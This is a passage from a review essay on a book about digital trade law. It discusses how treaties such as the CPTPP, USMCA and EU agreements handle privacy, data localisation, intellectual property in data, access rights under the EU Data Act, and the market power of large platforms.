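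American-influenced treaties tend toward the opposite problem. The CPTPP requires each member to have a legal framework for personal information, but accepts laws that only enforce companies' voluntary promises. Burri concludes that the treaty gives trade priority over privacy. In *Cross-border data flows and privacy in global trade law*, Burri (2023) asks more generally whether trade has trumped data protection, testing the conjecture that trade law has gone too fast and too deep and encroached on domestic privacy laws, which develop more slowly. Burri's earlier count lends this some support, since only 8 of the 89 privacy provisions in the trade agreements were binding. But the count can't show whether any government weakened its privacy law because of a treaty, and under the EU's model clauses privacy would generally prevail over trade.

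The agreements the EU has signed vary more than its model suggests. *The Next Digital Trade Framework* (2026), a comparison with the CPTPP by the law firm Skadden, finds that the agreement with the United Kingdom protects data transfer mechanisms of general application. Yakovleva and van Hoboken thought the UK agreement gave privacy regulators less freedom than the model and could not tell whether it was a departure from the EU's usual approach. The New Zealand agreement preserves privacy protections and excludes government-held information and certain measures concerning Māori. The Chile agreement applies general, security and prudential exceptions to digital trade.

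The agreement with Japan has changed the most. In 2019 it only committed the parties to revisit data flows within three years. A later protocol prohibits several kinds of restriction, including requiring prior approval for transfers. The EU has therefore accepted binding rules on data flows that it once avoided, but it has not settled on one formula for protecting privacy. New Zealand's terms also suggest that a partner can secure protection for interests that the EU's model leaves out.

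### Beyond individual privacy

Data rules affect interests other than privacy. South Centre's *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026) argues that limits on regulating data flows could also undermine AI policy and rules on non-personal data.

Yakovleva and van Hoboken made a similar point with the phrase "algorithmic learning deficit". The phrase appears only in their title, but from their argument it fairly clearly means that a country can supply plenty of data and gain little of the knowledge that AI extracts from it. Recent treaties may make this worse by requiring data to flow freely while protecting the algorithms that contain the knowledge. Most of the gain goes to countries whose companies can process data on a large scale. Yakovleva and van Hoboken cite UN figures from 2019 in which China and the United States had 90 percent of the market value of the seventy largest digital platforms,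 and the EU only 3.6 percent.

Data protection law can do little about this. Training turns personal records into an aggregate model that may no longer count as personal data, and readings from factory machines may never have been personal. The law also gives rights to individuals but does not address how countries share the gains. Yakovleva and van Hoboken therefore want EU trade negotiators to consider cybersecurity, digital sovereignty and the economic value of data alongside privacy.

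They do not propose restricting non-personal data, and they admit that a country that keeps its data at home may still lack the means to use it. This limits what better treaty exceptions could achieve, because exceptions do not provide engineers or computing power. Their argument is still relevant to Indonesia's 2025 promise about transfers of personal data to the United States, where many of the companies able to learn from such data are based.

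Irion's chapter, Chapter 11, is about enforcement. Human rights are universal in principle, but national institutions enforce them, and online services operate across borders more easily than regulators can. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that handle the data of people in the EU, yet European authorities may lack the power to enforce it abroad. When they rely on large platforms to carry out their orders, they make those platforms more powerful. Irion fears that treaty commitments to free data flows would strengthen companies while leaving the protection of rights to institutions that already struggle to provide it.

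Irion proposes a new bargain in which governments that open their borders to data also recognize one another's responsibility to hold AI accountable under domestic human rights law. Governments would have room to experiment, and trade bodies would not write a uniform code of digital rights. But a government can also use that freedom to protect local companies. The necessity test exists partly to catch such cases, and Irion does not explain how a tribunal should otherwise tell a genuine experiment from a disguised trade barrier.

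Technology might make that judgment easier. In chapter 9, *Futuring Digital Privacy*, Gasser describes three ways law has responded to new technology. Courts may apply old rules, as American judges did when they used nineteenth-century ideas of privacy in cases against Google. Lawmakers may adjust the rules gradually or rethink the whole approach. Gasser favors a version of the last, a "recoding" of privacy law in which lawyers and computer scientists develop legal standards and technical tools together.

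One such tool is differential privacy, which the United States Census has adopted. It adds random noise to statistical results so that no one can learn much about any individual from them. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the analyst chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by no more than about 10.5 percent. Another tool, secure multiparty computation, lets several organizations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Researchers have used it to study pay gaps.

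Gasser's proposal concerns privacy law in general, but it is relevant to the necessity test. A complaining government could argue that these tools make a ban on transfers unnecessary. The defending government could use the same mathematics to state exactly how much protection it requires, and to show why removing names is not enough when others can combine datasets to re-identify people.

The tools would not resolve every case. Differential privacy works for statistics about many people, but Dr. AI needs a clear picture of one patient's skin. It also would not reduce the learning deficit, because it is designed to let analysts learn about a population without learning about any one person in it.

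## Who controls data: national rules, ownership and market power

A modern car sends its manufacturer data about its engine, location and driver. Three kinds of control over that data are easy to confuse. A government can decide whether the data may leave the country. The driver or the manufacturer may have a legal right to use it or to stop others from using it. A manufacturer with data from millions of cars also has market power, because an independent garage or a new competitor can't easily get similar data. A rule about one kind of control may not affect the others. For example, requiring the manufacturer to keep its data on local servers doesn't give the driver a right to see it or help the garage get it.

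### State control in China, Latin America and Canada

In *Data Regulation with Chinese Characteristics* (2021), the book's twelfth chapter, Gao describes how Chinese regulators first focused on the Internet's hardware, then its software, content and finally data. In 1996, two years after China connected to the Internet, the government required all international connections to pass through official gateways, where it could block foreign websites. Rules from 1998 prohibited connecting by "any other means", which Gao takes to include virtual private networks, which many people use to get around such blocks. From 2000, online services had to stop the spread of prohibited material on their sites and report it, or risk losing their licenses.

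Article 37 of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal information and important data from their Chinese operations in China. Before sending any of it abroad, they must show a business need and pass a security assessment. Official guidance defines this infrastructure broadly, including websites with more than a million daily visitors, platforms with more than ten million registered users, and smaller operators if a breach could seriously harm the government's image. Gao illustrates the possible reach of these criteria with BGI, a genomics company that China's science ministry fined in 2018 for sending human genome information abroad. Because the fine did not come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of online content, the case is weak evidence of how the government applies Article 37.

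Gao concludes that security is the key to Chinese data regulation. The Cyberspace Administration must keep the Internet secure but has no duty to help the industry grow. China took the same approach to the WTO talks on electronic commerce. In 2019 it acknowledged the importance of the "trade-related aspects" of data flows. Gao thinks this wording could exclude free services such as Google's search engine, because nobody buys them. Gao also suggests that Chinese e-commerce may have succeeded despite China's data controls, because the market is so large. Shaffer gives the controls part of the credit, but neither explanation gives a small country much reason to copy them.

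China has since extended its data laws and relaxed some of them. *A Preliminary Discussion on International Rules for Data Trade* describes a framework that also includes the Data Security Law and a law on personal information, both in force since 2021. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration exempted many routine transfers, including those by companies outside critical infrastructure that send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people abroad each year. Maciel reports that China now formally treats data as a factor of production, like land and labor. A government that wants companies to trade data has to balance security against growth more than Gao's account suggests. Still, security comes first in the Asia-Pacific trade agreement RCEP, which China signed in late 2020. The agreement has rules on data flows and localization, but each member decides which restrictions its essential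 security requires, and the others cannot dispute this.

In the thirteenth chapter, Rodrigo Polanco asks whether Latin American countries are adopting similar rules. Their trade agreements suggest that they are. These countries had joined 62 of the 116 agreements worldwide with e-commerce provisions, and about half of those with provisions on data flows. Many of the newer agreements repeat the CPTPP's wording. But Polanco counts any agreement with at least one Latin American member, including the CPTPP and the USMCA, so the totals include rules that these governments signed but may not have written.

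National privacy laws in the region differ more. When Polanco wrote, Peru, Colombia and Panama generally limited transfers of personal data to countries with adequate protection, while Chile had no such limit. Polanco warns that a country that copies the GDPR's transfer rules might breach its trade agreements. The 2017 agreement between Argentina and Chile reduces that risk by requiring each country to protect data it receives from the other about as well as the other does. Peru's privacy law instead permits transfers under treaties on data flows, which Polanco takes to include trade agreements. This exception avoids a conflict but weakens privacy protection somewhat.

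Chile has since adopted a law much like the one Polanco had in mind. Law 21.719, published in December 2024 and due to take effect on 1 December 2026, creates a data protection agency and restricts transfers to countries without adequate protection. If a CPTPP partner complained, Chile would have to defend those restrictions under the treaty's public-policy exception.

Veronese, Silveira and colleagues (2023) found through field research that EU law has influenced Latin American data protection far more than the Council of Europe's treaties have. In *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, McNicholas and Crum (2024) report that data protection laws worldwide are becoming more alike, but that they are clustering by region more than they are continuing to converge on the EU's texts. They think many new laws come from emulation rather than learning from results, in which case the spread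 of a rule is weak evidence that it works.

Canada belongs to both the CPTPP and the USMCA. In *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* (2021, chapter 14), Leblond argues that these commitments could make future Canadian data protection ineffective. Similar rules at the WTO would give many more governments the same problem, since they would not know how far they could restrict data flows until a panel ruled.

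One of Leblond's examples is an April 2019 proposal by Canada's Privacy Commissioner. Canadian law already made a company responsible for personal data that it passed to a contractor, at home or abroad. The Commissioner also wanted companies to get people's consent before moving their data out of Canada. Leblond cites the law professor Michael Geist, who thought a panel could find the consent requirement more restrictive than necessary, because Canada had long maintained that holding companies responsible was enough protection.

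Canada could reply that a consent rule is not a ban, and that people need a chance to refuse because a company's responsibility has limits: no contract can stop a foreign government from ordering a contractor to hand over data. This is a reasonable defense under the CPTPP. It is weaker under the USMCA, where a footnote denies the exception to measures that treat transfers differently solely because they cross a border, in a way that puts other members' service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. A rule that required consent for a contractor in Ohio but not for one in Ontario would probably fall under that footnote.

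The Commissioner dropped the proposal in September 2019 after businesses objected, so no panel ever considered the question. Since September 2023, Quebec has instead required companies to assess the privacy risks before sending personal information outside the province, and they may send it only if it will receive adequate protection. Because this rule treats other provinces and foreign countries alike, it would be easier to defend. Leblond is therefore right that the agreements constrain Canada, but the example suggests that they limit its choice of rules more than its ability to regulate.

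Leblond also objects that unelected panelists should not make such important decisions. According to The Logic's *Canada must offer USMCA’s data provisions to other trading partners*, Canada's chief negotiator, Steve Verheul, told a parliamentary committee that the rules came largely from consultations with provinces and industry. This partly answers the complaint, although consulting unnamed companies is not the same as consulting the public. Leblond would move data rules from the WTO to a separate international standards board, whose members could exchange data freely if they enforced its standards. That board would also be unelected, and China, the United States and the EU would still have to agree on its standards.

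### Owning data and having access to it

Intellectual property law partly determines whether a company can stop others from using its data. The seventh chapter, *TRIPS Meets Big Data* (Gervais, 2021), defines big data by its volume, variety, speed of arrival and reliability, which together make it valuable. The chapter distinguishes collecting the data from analysing it later, which may involve text and data mining (using software to search for patterns). The two stages raise different problems under TRIPS.

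TRIPS gives a collection of data copyright protection only if someone's selection or arrangement of the contents amounts to an intellectual creation, and the protection does not extend to the data itself. A carmaker whose sensors record everything automatically has selected very little, so it probably has no copyright in the result. Trade secret protection suits the carmaker better. It covers information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But it only prevents others from obtaining or using the information dishonestly, so a competitor may still collect the same readings from its own cars.

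At the analysis stage, a company may need to copy other people's articles or photographs so that its software can search them. TRIPS has no specific exception for data mining, but it lets governments create copyright exceptions for special cases, provided these don't conflict with normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the owner. A country may therefore be able to allow mining, but it doesn't have to. TRIPS helps a company that keeps a large dataset secret more than one that needs access to it.

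TRIPS also governs how customs authorities enforce intellectual property rights, which Xavier Seuba examines in the eighth chapter in light of big data and AI. Burri presents the chapter as a study of the opportunities and challenges in adapting the law. AI is attractive mainly because customs officers can open only a small share of parcels, and software can pick out the riskiest. But under TRIPS, officers who hold goods on their own initiative should have prima facie evidence, enough to suggest an infringement unless someone rebuts it. A high risk score based on a sender's location and past shipments may justify opening a parcel, but it doesn't show that the handbags inside are fake. Holding goods on the score alone would delay honest exporters from places with a bad record, and TRIPS forbids enforcement that creates barriers to legitimate trade.

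In Chapter 15, Florent Thouvenin and Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux compare two ways of dealing with data that companies keep to themselves. The EU could create property rights in data or give people and businesses the right to access it.

If drivers owned the data from their cars, a company that wanted to study a million cars would have to identify and negotiate with a million owners. Ownership would often be unclear, because several people may drive a car and its cameras record others. Drivers might not benefit either. Because owners can sell their property, the manufacturer could require buyers to hand over their rights to the data as a condition of getting the car, and then forbid them to use the data. The GDPR, by contrast, lets people withdraw their consent to the use of personal data.

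An access right lets the driver demand a copy of the data without settling who owns it. A garage can do the same if the law extends the right to it. A 2007 EU regulation already required carmakers to give independent garages repair information for a reasonable fee. Thouvenin and Tamò-Larrieux suggest a similar rule for trade secrets in general. A business that needed another company's data, for instance to enter a related market, could obtain a compulsory license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The GDPR would still protect any personal data.

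Their case against ownership is strong, particularly on the cost of all those negotiations. A law could forbid people to sell their rights in personal data outright, but those rights would then be much like those the GDPR already gives them. Their case for access is less complete. They doubt that well-designed access rights would seriously discourage companies from collecting data, but offer no evidence. A manufacturer that pays for sensors in order to sell its own repairs might install fewer if rival garages could use the readings.

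The EU has since chosen a right of access to data from connected products. Its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives drivers free access to the data their cars generate and lets them have it sent to a garage. The garage may have to pay the manufacturer reasonable compensation. The Act is narrower than the license that Thouvenin and Tamò-Larrieux proposed. It does not cover all trade secrets, a garage can get the data only at the driver's request, and the manufacturer can keep the conclusions it draws from the data. Nobody may use the data to develop a competing car. In exceptional cases, the manufacturer can refuse to share trade secrets if doing so would very likely cause it serious economic damage.

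One part of the Act comes close to ownership, because the manufacturer may use non-personal data from the car only under a contract with the user. Most buyers will probably accept that contract when they buy the car, much as Thouvenin and Tamò-Larrieux predicted for property rights. But no contract can take away the user's right of access, so a driver who signs without reading it can still send the data to a garage. Access rights therefore have a practical advantage over property that people can sell.

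The Act makes it easier for a garage to obtain data, but it also requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where such access would conflict with European law.

### Market power

The book has no chapter on competition law. In the introduction, Burri attributes the strength of firms such as Google, Amazon and Baidu to their early lead and to two-sided markets, in which a company serves two groups that need each other, such as users and advertisers. In a footnote, she refers readers to her own introduction to big data and competition law, published in a different collection in 2019.

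Thouvenin and Tamò-Larrieux reject competition law as a way to obtain data. Under EU law, it helps only if the company that holds the data dominates a market and abuses its position. Authorities struggle to define markets in the data economy, and a case can take up to ten years, by which time a small competitor may have closed. Thouvenin and Tamò-Larrieux therefore prefer rules that set the conditions for access in advance. The EU's Digital Markets Act now does this for some of the largest platforms. Since March 2024, Google has had to offer rival search engines data on rankings, searches and clicks on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Data Act also bars companies covered by the Digital Markets Act from receiving data at a user's request.

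Aaronson's closing essay considers market power from the perspective of the people who supply the data. It cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee's description of a cycle in which more data improves a product, which attracts more users, who provide more data. Aaronson argues that data needs its own rules because, unlike other traded things, the same data can cross borders repeatedly within moments, often without a sale, and many types of data are public goods. The claim about public goods is only partly right. Many people can use the same data at once, but companies routinely keep data from others, which would be impossible with a pure public good. Aaronson is more persuasive in arguing that people are the source of much of this data but cannot control how companies use it.

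One of Aaronson's examples involves all three kinds of control. Zimbabwe agreed to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese company that wanted more varied faces to improve its recognition software. The state had the power to give the data away, the citizens had no right that prevented it, and the company gained an advantage over its competitors. Aaronson wants countries to adopt national plans for public and personal data before they negotiate trade rules, and suggests that the world may need a body that sets standards for data, as the International Labour Organization does for working conditions. Better planning might have protected Zimbabwe's citizens, but it would not by itself have produced a local company able to compete with CloudWalk.

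Trade agreements may make it harder for governments to foster competitors to the dominant American firms. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that the CPTPP and the USMCA do this by forbidding discrimination against foreign digital products. The ban does limit rules that favor local products, but both agreements exempt subsidies, and a competition law that treats all companies alike does not discriminate. Keeping data in the country is not an adequate substitute for such policies. Maciel argues that local servers do not necessarily create local value without other measures, such as competition policy.

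The lack of a chapter on competition law is a weakness, because Burri uses the power of a few companies to explain why data matters. Trade rules mainly restrain governments. If they require a country to let data leave, and no other law makes the receiving companies share it, the companies with the most data will probably gain the most. Trade law already addresses competition in telecommunications. In the 1990s many WTO members adopted commitments known as the Reference Paper, which requires them to stop dominant operators from misusing competitors' information or withholding technical information that competitors need. The book could have examined whether similar commitments would work for digital platforms.

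The omission matters little for the chapters that interpret existing treaties, since the meaning of a commitment on data processing doesn't depend on how many companies sell that service. It matters more for the book's search for new models of data governance, because a model could secure both free data flows and strong privacy and still leave the independent garage unable to compete with the manufacturer.
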